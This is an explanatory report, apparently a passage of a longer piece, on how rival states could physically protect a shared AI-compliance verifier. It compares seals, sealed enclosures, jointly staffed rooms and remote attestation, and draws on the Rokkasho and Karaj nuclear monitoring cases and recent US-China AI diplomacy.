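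Their claim to need no mutually trusted processor covers only the gateway. They leave later examination of the data out of scope and refer readers to a facility that relies on attestation. Cankaya is the lead author of both papers, so the papers are not independent support for the idea. But Harack and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2025, asking whether the host, the inspecting party and a credible third party could each supply a system that computes the same hashes, with an automatic alert if the hashes differ.

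### A jointly run data center or a mathematical proof

Harack and colleagues propose examining the host's data in a mutually verified data center, which the parties build, maintain and guard together on neutral territory. The host sends its encrypted records there, and the inspecting party sends its tests. The computers check the records against the earlier hashes, run the tests, give the results to both sides and then delete the data.

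This takes the machine out of the host's control, so the host can't cut the power or send soldiers into the building. The parties also need to guard only one or a few sites, instead of a room at every data center. But the host's secrets have to leave its territory, which they never do in Cankaya's design, even in encrypted form.

Even in a neutral building, both sides must still trust the chip maker's keys, because the plan relies on confidential computing, in which chips isolate the data and attest to the software. Harack and colleagues accept that a capable state might find flaws in this technology and steal data or corrupt the checks. The parties could instead put three separately sourced computers in the neutral data center. That would combine the advantages of the two designs, but the host would still have to send its data there.

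Confidential computing has the one advantage of letting the inspecting party keep part of its test secret from the host. With separate computers, the host's computer can confirm a verdict only by running the same test, so the host sees the test. The inspecting party can recover some of the benefit by introducing new tests after the host has committed to the records.

Cankaya's fallback plan would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs. These mathematical proofs convince the inspecting party that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. The host's own computers produce them, so no foreign machine handles the records.

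The obstacle is the amount of computing that the proofs require. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one NVIDIA A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Ten such chips could produce about 1,100 proofs a day. If the inspecting party chose the jobs at random and all the proofs succeeded, it could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.28 percent of the day's jobs broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times as large would need about ten times as much computing for each proof.

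The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't naturally reproduce the rounding of AI chips. Imitating that rounding inside a proof remains an open problem. Proving an AI judge's verdict would take even more computing, since the host would have to prove the judge's run as well as the original job.

### What exists so far

Several of the parts are ordinary products, but the complete designs exist only on paper.

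| Part | Status according to Cankaya and Cankaya and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Optical splitters and isolators | On sale; splitters at the speeds of the newest data center links still need testing |
| Network taps | In commercial use; the German stock exchange uses 60 devices to record its traffic |
| Device that removes hidden messages from packets | Researchers built one on a programmable switch; nobody has built one into fixed FPGA logic |
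| Oxford gateway | Design, with a simulation that ran at about 39 million bits a second |
| Software that imitates another chip's rounding | Proof of concept for one small model |
| Controller and untrusted accelerator | Design, with related prototypes such as TrustGuard |
| Room with three computers | Design |

The simulated gateway was about 2,600 times slower than a single 100-gigabit cable. Cankaya and colleagues expect specialised hardware to close that gap, because other devices already process traffic at such speeds.

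Cankaya and colleagues suggest a small first demonstration with one server that runs a model, one FPGA gateway and one server that checks the records. To test the auditing room, the builders would have to add computers from at least two other makers, show that uncompromised machines agree for months at a time, and then pay hostile experts to try to make the machines agree on a false verdict.

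## What happens when a seal is broken or the computers disagree?

A broken seal shows that something went wrong, but not who caused it. Builders knock seals with scaffolding, sensors drift as they age, and AI chips fail even when nobody touches them. Cankaya gives three possible causes for a hash that does not match: an attempt to evade the rules, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, and an error in how the checking software handled an unusual case.

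### How much one alarm proves

Suppose a sensor on the rack raises an alarm in 90 percent of checks where someone has tampered and in 2 percent of checks where nobody has. If the inspecting party puts the chance of tampering at 1 percent before each check, 10,000 checks would include 100 cases of tampering, and 90 of them would raise an alarm. The other 9,900 would produce 198 false alarms. Only 90 of the 288 alarms would be genuine, so a single alarm means a 31 percent chance of tampering.

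The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the sensor reports weekly, 1 percent per check is already a suspicious assumption, since it implies about a 40 percent chance of at least one attempt a year. After the same alarm, an inspecting party that starts from 0.1 percent should put the chance of tampering at 4 percent, and one that starts from 10 percent should put it at 83 percent. Two ministers in the same government who start from different figures could therefore reasonably draw opposite conclusions from one broken seal.

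A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would then raise an alarm in 81 of the 100 cases of tampering and about 4 of the 9,900 innocent checks, so if both go off, there is a 95 percent chance of tampering. But a power cut or a bump from a trolley can set off both at once. The table shows the effect of these shared false alarms, assuming that each sensor still detects real tampering independently.

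| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of tampering after two alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| One in ten | 78% |
| Half | 45% |
| All | 29% |

In the last row, the second alarm slightly lowers the figure, because an innocent cause always sets off both sensors, while real tampering sometimes sets off only one. The parties should therefore choose sensors that fail for different reasons, with separate power supplies and different manufacturers.

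They can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the equipment for months in a place where nobody has a reason to tamper with it. Cankaya wants such tests to identify the typical false alarms and what causes them.

### Alarms that a host can explain away

For deterring a covert adversary, Cankaya uses a slightly simpler condition than the one worked out for seals, which he takes from Aumann and Lindell's work in cryptography. With d again the chance of detection, L the cost of being caught and G the gain, cheating does not pay when

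d × L > G.

If L is nine times G, d has to exceed 11 percent. (The figure for seals was 10 percent because a host that was caught also lost the gain.)

Detection deters tampering only if the inspecting party acts on it. If a is the chance that the inspecting party traces an alarm to tampering and responds, the condition for deterrence becomes d × a × L > G. If a sensor catches 90 percent of attempts but the inspecting party dismisses nine alarms out of ten as malfunctions, d × a is only 9 percent, and the gain from tampering exceeds the expected loss.

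A host can encourage such dismissals by neglecting maintenance. If neglect raises the false-alarm rate from 2 to 10 percent, the chance of tampering after one alarm falls from 31 to 8 percent. Repeated alarms are harder to dismiss, however. With weekly checks and a 2 percent false-alarm rate, an honest host would have about one alarm a year, and four or more in only about one year in fifty. Both parties should therefore log every anomaly from the first day, including the ones they explain.

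Cankaya expects an agreement to collapse quickly if the inspecting party makes the opposite mistake and treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. He cites the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as a warning.

### Two hours of darkness at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, built to extract plutonium from spent fuel, has had several innocent failures of this kind. In August 2020, staff who were fitting protective covers over inspection seals found that an IAEA seal and a Japanese government seal were already damaged. The operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), concluded that workers taking down scaffolding had probably hit them with a pipe.

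A more serious failure came on January 28, 2023, according to an evaluation by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2024). An IAEA camera recorded two hours of darkness in a room through which spent fuel passes on its way to a cutting machine. JNFL had warned the IAEA that electrical work would turn off some of the room's lights, and eight of the 11 lamps went out as planned. The other three, on a backup supply, should have stayed on, and one would have been enough for the camera. But all three had already burned out, in 2017, 2018 and 2021. Maintenance staff had not replaced them because the other lamps gave enough light for their work and the manufacturer had stopped making the bulbs.

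Nobody at the plant noticed. Twelve days later, an IAEA inspector who had looked at the pictures wrote to JNFL, which found the cause within hours and replied that evening. JNFL also checked the crane's operating log, which showed no movement of fuel during the blackout, but the log was the host's own record and so did not settle the matter. According to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC, 2023), the IAEA indicated that the blackout might have interrupted its continuous monitoring of the plant's fuel pool, so inspectors might have to verify the fuel again. CNIC's *News Watch*, from a Japanese citizens' group, reported that JNFL's president said the agency and the government would work to confirm that no fuel had been misplaced. Japan's regulator, the NRA, later published a statement that follow-up work had shown no diversion to weapons.

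JNFL replaced the bulbs within a month, but the regulator sent back the company's first report because its analysis of causes was inadequate. The regulator's staff judged a second report adequate only in March 2024, after JNFL had assigned three more people to assess how planned work would affect inspections. In less than ten months of trial checks, JNFL's staff reported 23 burned-out lamps in monitored areas. They also reviewed 701 planned jobs and found that 37 could have affected inspection equipment. A data center would also regularly have monitoring problems with innocent causes.

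When a seal is broken, inspectors can't recount a rack of computers the way they can recount nuclear fuel. But the parties can check every verdict a shared verifier has given since the last clean inspection by having a fresh machine examine the records behind them, provided that the host has kept those records.

### When the host takes the cameras down

At Rokkasho, the operator wanted the monitoring restored. Iran responded differently at its Karaj workshop, which made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. In June 2021, an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, destroyed one of the IAEA's four cameras there and badly damaged another. Euronews (2021) reported that Iran then removed all four.

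Inspectors saw the cameras again in September. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the remains, and IAEA head Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency could not recover continuity of knowledge over what the cameras had recorded. An Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the storage device (Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*). When reporters asked Grossi in December whether that could be true, he replied, "We have doubts about that" (AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021)).

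That month the two sides agreed on new cameras, exchanges of information and meetings of experts, according to Crisis Group. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* cites unnamed officials who said that Iran had by then made parts for about 170 centrifuges since August. The new cameras monitored little. A month after inspectors regained access, Iran told the agency that it was moving the work to Isfahan, and it later moved the Karaj machines to Natanz, The Jerusalem Post reported. The agreement restored monitoring from December onward but could not make up for the missing months.

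Iran's later break with the IAEA went much further. Inspectors were at its nuclear sites almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, but Iran then kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. Its safeguards agreement requires it to file a "special report" on its nuclear material after events such as attacks or earthquakes, but it refused, and European powers reimposed UN sanctions (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025)). In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Two months later, the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It did not know where 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was.

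In both cases the IAEA knew that its monitoring had been cut off, but seals and cameras could not make Iran let it resume. A host could likewise expel the inspecting party from the verifier's room, and the inspecting party would know at the latest when the next weekly report failed to arrive. It would then depend on its political options. Under a reciprocal agreement, it could threaten to expel the host's people from its own data centers, which the IAEA cannot do, but carrying out the threat would probably end the agreement.

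Karaj also shows that a third party can cause an alarm. A state that wanted two rivals' agreement to fail might damage the rack so that each suspects the other.

### What the parties should settle beforehand

Cankaya wants the parties to agree on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation that reliably establish whether the cause was technical error or malice. He leaves the details open, partly because they are political. One possible sequence follows, with illustrative time limits measured from the alarm.

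| Step | Time limit | What the host opens | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 1 day | Equipment logs and power records | A cause that the inspecting party's own sensors confirm |
| Joint visit | 5 days | The room, the outside of the rack and video from around the alarm | Physical traces that fit the explanation |
| Replacement | 2 weeks | The inside of the rack, while technicians install a spare | The same verdicts from the spare on the same records |
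| Laboratory | 3 months | The suspect parts | A cause that both sides' experts accept |
| Finding | 4 months | Nothing more | A ruling of fault, tampering or undetermined |

The last option is necessary because physical evidence sometimes cannot settle what happened, as with the missing recording unit at Karaj. Without it, the parties would have to accuse the host or clear it on weak evidence. An undetermined finding could automatically place a small burden on the host, such as a doubled sample of records for the next six months, so that every unexplained alarm has a consequence even without proof of guilt. The burden has to stay small because honest hosts will sometimes bear it too.

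Each investigation that reaches the replacement step uses up a spare unit. With four spares and one such investigation a year, the parties would run out in four years, or sooner if units also break down in ordinary use. They also need a rule that nobody moves damaged equipment until both sides have photographed it, and a second copy of the video in a separate sealed box, so that the recording survives if a camera is destroyed.

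A neutral laboratory could examine seals, panels and cables, which hold none of the host's secrets. Parts with memory should stay in the building, so the laboratory's experts would have to examine them there. The parties could test the laboratory in advance by giving it a mix of altered and untouched parts, just as they would test whether inspectors can spot defeated seals.

Whether the verifier keeps running after an alarm should depend on which party is at risk. If a seal breaks, the risk is a forged verdict, which would harm the inspecting party. The machine can continue, because otherwise anyone who can trip a sensor could halt the checks, but its verdicts should remain provisional until a clean unit has reproduced them. If a radio detector picks up a signal from the rack, the host's data may be leaking, so the host should be free to stop supplying records immediately. The parties could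 check the backlog later, as they would after an emergency entry.

When the separately supplied computers disagree, the parties can narrow down the cause before opening any of them. They first repeat the check. A disagreement caused by a random bit flip will probably not recur, but one caused by a false declaration by the host or a software error will. If one computer keeps giving a different answer, its owner can run the record on a spare of the same design. If the spare agrees with the other computers, the original unit is faulty or someone has altered it. If the spare gives the same odd answer, the likely cause is a difference in software or a change that the supplier made to every unit.

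### Will rivals use ambiguity to demand more access?

According to an article in War on the Rocks, in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The article attributes both numbers to political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. The article argues that in AI agreements, too, measures that protect a host's secrets leave some uncertainty, which opponents of the agreement in the other country can use to demand more assurance.

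Hosts can also distrust inspectors. When the US State Department offered 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran objected that the reward could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. A host of a shared verifier might similarly suspect that the inspecting party tripped its own sensor to get into the room.

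A fixed sequence of steps limits both problems, because after an alarm the inspecting party may take only the next step. The parties could also cap the number of joint visits. With weekly checks and a 2 percent false-alarm rate, a cap of three visits a year would cover an honest host's false alarms in 98 percent of years. At a 5 percent rate, false alarms would exceed the cap in about a quarter of years, and the argument over access would start again. Reducing false alarms before the agreement begins may therefore do more to prevent such disputes than bargaining over the cap.

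A cap on visits creates a loophole, since a host could use them up with staged faults and then tamper. Alarms caused by the host's poor maintenance, such as Rokkasho's burned-out lamps, should not count toward the cap. The two sides would sometimes disagree about which alarms those were, and a government that wanted to leave the agreement could use any such dispute as a pretext.

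## How do cost and intrusiveness compare with remote attestation?

Under physical custody, investigating an alarm takes staff, spare parts and a foreign team inside the host's building. Remote attestation avoids most of this because nobody has to visit. Two governments will want to know how much more expensive and intrusive physical custody is, and what they gain from it.

### Four arrangements for one site

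Take the example data center, with 10,000 AI chips and one verifier in a side room. The parties could protect the verifier in any of these ways:

- With attestation alone, the host keeps the rack and the inspecting party checks its signed reports from abroad.
- With attestation, seals and cameras, the inspecting party also seals the rack, both sides film it, and inspectors visit once a month.
- With a sealed enclosure, a tamper-evident box surrounds the rack and inspectors examine it four times a year. The rack signs its reports with a key created inside the box, so the inspecting party doesn't need a chip maker's certificate.
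- With a jointly staffed room, three separately supplied computers check every record, and two people from each side watch the room day and night.

The cost estimates in the table use illustrative round numbers of $40,000 for each AI chip, including its share of the server and network, and $200,000 a year for each full-time post, including travel and housing. They leave out costs that all four arrangements share, such as reviewing the verifier's software and recording the data center's traffic.

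| | Attestation alone | Attestation, seals and cameras | Sealed enclosure | Jointly staffed room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The chip maker protects its keys, even from its own government, and the host can't extract them | The host can't defeat the seals and the cameras at the same moment | Nobody can open the box without leaving a mark, and the parts inside were honest | The host has not compromised both of the other computers, and the guards are loyal |
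| What it can miss | Forged certificates, stolen keys, changes to the running software | A skilled entry during a power cut, a trojan from the factory | An entry that leaves no mark, a trojan from the factory | A flaw that the computers share, a bribed team |
| Set-up cost | $0.3 million for a server with eight chips | The same, plus seals and cameras | $0.6 million for two servers, plus $0.4–2 million to design the box | $1 million for three servers, plus a shielded room and new software |
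| Running cost per year, both sides | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $0.3 million | $4.2 million |
| Time to deploy | Available now for less sensitive checks | Months | One to three years | Weeks or months is the goal, but nobody has built one |
| What outsiders see | Chip identities, firmware and software versions | Also the rack, its cables and video of the room | The room and the rack, four times a year | The room and everyone who enters it, at all hours |

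The enclosure's design cost of two to ten person-years and its deployment time are both Petrie and Aarne's estimates. Cankaya set the goal of weeks or months for separate computers. The parties would pay to design the box or the room's software only once, however many sites used it.

Running costs start with one post, split between the two sides, to follow software updates and maintain the list of accepted keys. Monthly three-day visits by two inspectors and two escorts add 144 working days a year, or about two-thirds of a post, and reviewing the video might take another post. For the enclosure, quarterly five-day visits by four inspectors and four escorts add 160 working days a year. The staffed room costs about eight times as much to run as the next most expensive arrangement because it needs people in the building at all times.

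Less frequent inspections save money but leave more verdicts in doubt when inspectors find a broken seal. A rack that issues weekly verdicts may have issued four or five since the last monthly visit, or 13 since the last quarterly one. The guards in a staffed room should notice an entry the same day.

### Staffing a room around the clock

If each side keeps two people on duty day and night, it must cover 2 × 24 × 365 = 17,520 hours a year. One person working 220 eight-hour days covers 1,760 hours, so each side needs about ten full-time staff for one room, or about twenty in total.

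The real number would probably be higher, because these ten posts include no managers, interpreters or technicians. The American team at Votkinsk had 24 members, though it also had to watch gates and a perimeter.

Cankaya wants the parties to continuously monitor who enters or leaves the data center and which devices they touch, the cabling of the inspecting party's taps and sensors, the outside perimeter, and any suspicious radio signals or sounds from the servers. He would leave seals, optical parts and the accuracy of the sensors to occasional inspections. Cameras and sensors can do much of the continuous monitoring, but a person has to search visitors. Each additional place that needs a pair of guards from each side adds ten staff positions per side.

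Under a reciprocal agreement, each state staffs rooms in both countries. With N rooms in each country, each state needs 20N posts.

| Rooms in each country | Posts per state | Of these, posts abroad | Cost per state per year (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | $4 million |
| 10 | 200 | 100 | $40 million |
| 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $400 million |

These numbers are large even compared with nuclear inspections. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages about 11 days per location. One side's guards in a single verifier room would work 2,190 eight-hour shifts a year, so the IAEA's field days worldwide would cover one side's shifts in about six rooms. (A calendar day in the field is not quite the same as a shift, so the comparison is rough.)

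The IAEA carried out a little over two verification activities per location in 2024. It can manage with so few partly because inspectors can usually remeasure nuclear material, which they can't do with an AI chip.

A state could reduce the number of rooms by sending the records from several data centers to one room on its own territory. If ten data centers shared a room, each state would need 20 posts instead of 200. The inspecting party would lose little, because the host has already handed over the hashes and can't change the records on the way. But the host would concentrate its secrets in one place that its rival's staff occupy, and an accident in that room would halt checks on all ten data centers. The network taps would remain at each site and need protection there.

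### The 10 percent target

In Cankaya's judgment, political and commercial acceptance will depend on keeping the cost of verification below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. He applies this limit to the equipment that the parties add to a data center. It is harder to meet if the cost of guards and inspectors is included.

In the example, 10,000 chips cost $400 million, so the limits are $40 million and $4 million. Over five years, attestation alone would cost about $1.3 million, or 0.3 percent of the hardware cost. Adding seals and cameras would bring the total to about $3 million, or 0.7 percent. The enclosure would cost between $2.8 million and $4.4 million, or close to 1 percent. A staffed room would cost at least $22 million, or 5.5 percent, excluding shielding.

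The staffed room therefore meets the 10 percent limit but far exceeds the 1 percent goal. Its cost hardly depends on the size of the data center, so at these prices the percentage would fall below 1 at a site with about 55,000 chips and rise above 10 at a site with fewer than about 5,500. An agreement that required a staffed room at every data center would barely affect the largest AI companies but could be prohibitive for a university. Exempting small sites would remove that burden but would also give a host a reason to split a forbidden project among many small sites.

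Different assumptions would change these percentages but probably not which arrangements cost more. If a post cost $400,000 a year because the guards needed secure housing and regular flights home, the staffed room would cost almost 11 percent, while seals and cameras would still cost less than 2 percent.

### The computing cost of attestation

Attestation also uses some of a chip's capacity, because the chip has to encrypt data and keep it isolated. This hardly matters in the verifier itself. Even if the protection halved the speed of its eight chips, the parties could add eight more, which is 0.08 percent of the site's 10,000.

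The cost matters much more if every chip in the data center has to attest to its work. Losing 1 percent of speed is then equivalent to losing 100 chips, worth $4 million, and uses up the entire 1 percent goal. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on a chip's fast links takes roughly 3 percent of its computing power, which implies a loss of $12 million, more than half the cost of guarding one room for five years. Cryptographic proofs of inference need far more computing power. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* puts their overhead at about 72 times per chip, so 1 percent of the site's computing power would cover about one answer in 7,200.

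Attestation also needs physical protection if the data are valuable enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing usable today at a limited scale for computations of low sensitivity. For extremely sensitive ones, it expects verification to require serious investment in data center security. A host's military records would belong in that group. If the parties need guards, walls and cameras to keep the attestation key safe, they pay for attestation on top of physical custody rather than in place of it.

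### What the host gives up

A host might find a verifier too intrusive for several reasons, and a measure that addresses one can make another worse.

Round-the-clock guards in the verifier's room would expose much more of the host's secrets than monthly visits would. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. But over five years, guards would spend about 43,800 hours on site, and they could learn when new equipment arrives, who the senior engineers are and how the staff respond to an emergency.

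Attestation reveals nothing of this kind, but it gives a rival the exact versions of the firmware and software in use. A state with skilled hackers could check those versions against the flaws it knows. If every chip in the data center attested, the rival would also learn roughly how many chips the host has. For a single isolated rack, neither fact would help the rival much.

The host also loses some control over its site. If the room is staffed, the host can't move the rack, rewire the power supply or let in a repair crew without a rival's representatives watching, and its guards have to escort the representatives. The inspecting party has no authority over the rest of the building, but the host has to negotiate any work that affects the room.

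Attestation takes control away from the host in a less obvious way. The rack's reports count only if its software matches a version that both sides have approved. If the host's engineers discover a security flaw, they must wait for the inspecting party to review the repair before installing it, or the rack will fail its next check. The inspecting party could delay its approval and exploit the flaw in the meantime. The parties could limit this by agreeing on a deadline for reviewing urgent repairs and letting the host switch the rack off until then. But if the approval rule covered all 10,000 chips, switching them off would shut down the host's business.

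The last reason is dependence on a foreign supplier. Seals and cameras create little dependence because either side can make them and the parties can replace one design with another. Attestation creates much more, because AI chips come from a handful of companies.

### Chinese complaints about Nvidia chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track and remotely turn off the H20, a chip the company was preparing to sell in China. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

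The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), it said American AI experts had disclosed that the technology for locating Nvidia chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. US Senator Tom Cotton had also openly proposed part of what Chinese officials feared. CGTN pointed to his bill, introduced that May, which would require location checks in AI chips under export restrictions.

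Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia has since confirmed it was working on a tool for locating its chips, though it had not released one. It also reports that Lava, an Israeli security firm, has since identified 32 banned Nvidia chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Lava used Nvidia's own server health monitoring software, which outsiders can often reach and which doesn't always require a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were.

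The China Telecom case shows how ordinary maintenance tools can reveal to a foreign company what a data center contains. The opening isn't a back door, because an operator can close it by configuring the software properly. A Chinese official might see little difference between this and attestation, since in both cases an American chip reveals to outsiders what it is. But attestation does so openly, after the host has agreed to it, and the host can pass the message through a device that removes everything else. Whether Beijing would accept that distinction is a political question.

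The complaint may also have had commercial motives. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and warnings about American ones help persuade them. In August 2026, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first of Nvidia's more advanced H200 chips had reached ByteDance and Tencent, but that Chinese chips already dominated the market. Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind.

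This matters for attestation because the two sides' worries depend on who made the chips.

| Location of the verifier | Maker of its chips | What the host fears from the maker | What the inspecting party fears from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | American | Tracking, remote shutdown, hidden leaks | Little, though the host may still extract a key |
| China | Chinese | Little | Certificates for false reports |
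| United States | American | Little | Certificates for false reports |

Every row includes something to fear, and the second becomes the more likely case in China as it moves to its own chips. An agreement based on attestation alone would then require the United States to trust a Chinese manufacturer's signatures and China to trust an American manufacturer's. This might make a bargain easier, because each state would be asking for the same concession that it made, but it might also let both states cheat in the same way. Cankaya doubts that rivals will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments.

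A verifier needs spare parts for years, and US export controls can cut off the supply. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A Chinese host that agreed to a verifier with American chips would need enough spares in the building from the start, or a promise of supply that outlasts changes in trade policy.

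A jointly staffed room avoids most of the dependence, because each side relies on its own computer. But if the room were in China, the American computer would put AI chips on Chinese soil. Bessent said the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a license, so Washington would have to use the H200 or a slower chip, or accept that China might seize a better one. A seizure would also deprive the United States of a computer it trusted and let China study it. Losing a few chips would hardly change the balance of computing power between the two countries, but officials who spent years keeping such chips out of China might still object.

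### Views on what rivals would accept

Chinese and American specialists have begun to work together on verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification can help countries pursue shared AI safety commitments with more confidence that others are keeping theirs. They discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they treat as complementary, and consider how the two countries might do verification research that both could trust.

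The twelve researchers caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and engagement with governments and industry. They don't speak for either government, but their paper is evidence that researchers in both countries regard verification as a problem they can discuss. That makes it harder for either side to dismiss the subject as the other's trick.

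Some specialists on both sides seem to prefer methods that require no physical access. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research center, Dong supports tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong doesn't want the developer alone to keep those records. Dong also points out that cryptography can prove an event happened without revealing a model's weights or data. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, makes a similar case for computing techniques that show a rival only the result of a check.

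These arguments appeal to hosts because such methods expose little and require no foreign presence. The benefit to the inspecting party is less clear. A tamper-evident record is only as reliable as the machine that writes it, and that machine is in the host's building. Current proofs are too slow to cover more than a small sample. Governments that refused all visitors would probably have to accept weaker checks on less sensitive matters for some years.

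Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing, judging that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the parties could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort needs money, and several groups want the US government to support it.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In its own report, the institute recommends that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

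In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI would outweigh the downsides. They still want to speed up the development of verification technology, because they look for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* makes the stronger claim that verification would let the US and China pace automated AI development without naive trust in each other. It also credits verification technology with making extraordinary cooperation on nuclear weapons possible, which was true of missile inspections but not of checks on the warheads themselves.

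Research could pay for itself within a year or two if it allowed the parties to replace even a quarter of the guards. Staffing ten rooms in each country would cost each state about $40 million a year, so replacing a quarter of the guards would save each about $10 million a year. Designing the sealed enclosure would cost at most about $2 million, and the 10 to 40 person-years that Petrie and Aarne allow for a monitoring processor would cost $2 million to $8 million. Manufacturing and hostile testing would add to both.

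Beijing may find other parts of the American proposals harder to accept. Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China in AI, to buy time for managing risks and gain leverage in negotiations. A Chinese reader could see verification research as part of the same strategy. Conversely, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommends a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls.

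If McGuire is right about Beijing's intentions, there is more reason to demand strong checks, and a Chinese refusal of every check would reveal something about China's plans. However, the tighter export controls he recommends would give China another reason to distrust American chips, and therefore attestation. They would do less damage to arrangements in which each side brings its own computer.

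### The official dialogue

The US and Chinese governments are still a long way from discussing who might guard a shared verifier. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the agreement, and neither quoted passage mentions verification.

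According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described plans on November 10 for the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." Exchanging test methods doesn't require access to the other side's computers, so it avoids the hard questions about intrusiveness. It might still help, because two states can't build a shared AI verifier before they agree on what counts as a violation.

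Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for human control of AI, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails," but KJZZ noted that nobody had announced what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Trump may see no contradiction, since an arrangement between two countries leaves out the international bodies he dislikes. An agreement on a shared verifier would also be between two countries.

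The most specific result was an agreement between the two leaders, reported by Bessent, that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. This rule would be among the hardest to verify under any of the four arrangements, because the evidence would be in command systems that neither military would connect to a foreign device. A verifier would also have to judge whether an officer had really made a decision or only approved the machine's. Guards and seals could protect the verifier, but the records it would need are among the most secret either state has.

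Outside observers don't expect inspections soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, military uses and talent leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to concerns about access, verification and security.

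Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. As a modest next step, the two governments could let their experts test a verifier on harmless data at a site with no secrets. The test would cost little, expose nothing sensitive, and give both sides real figures for staffing, false alarms and repairs in place of estimates.
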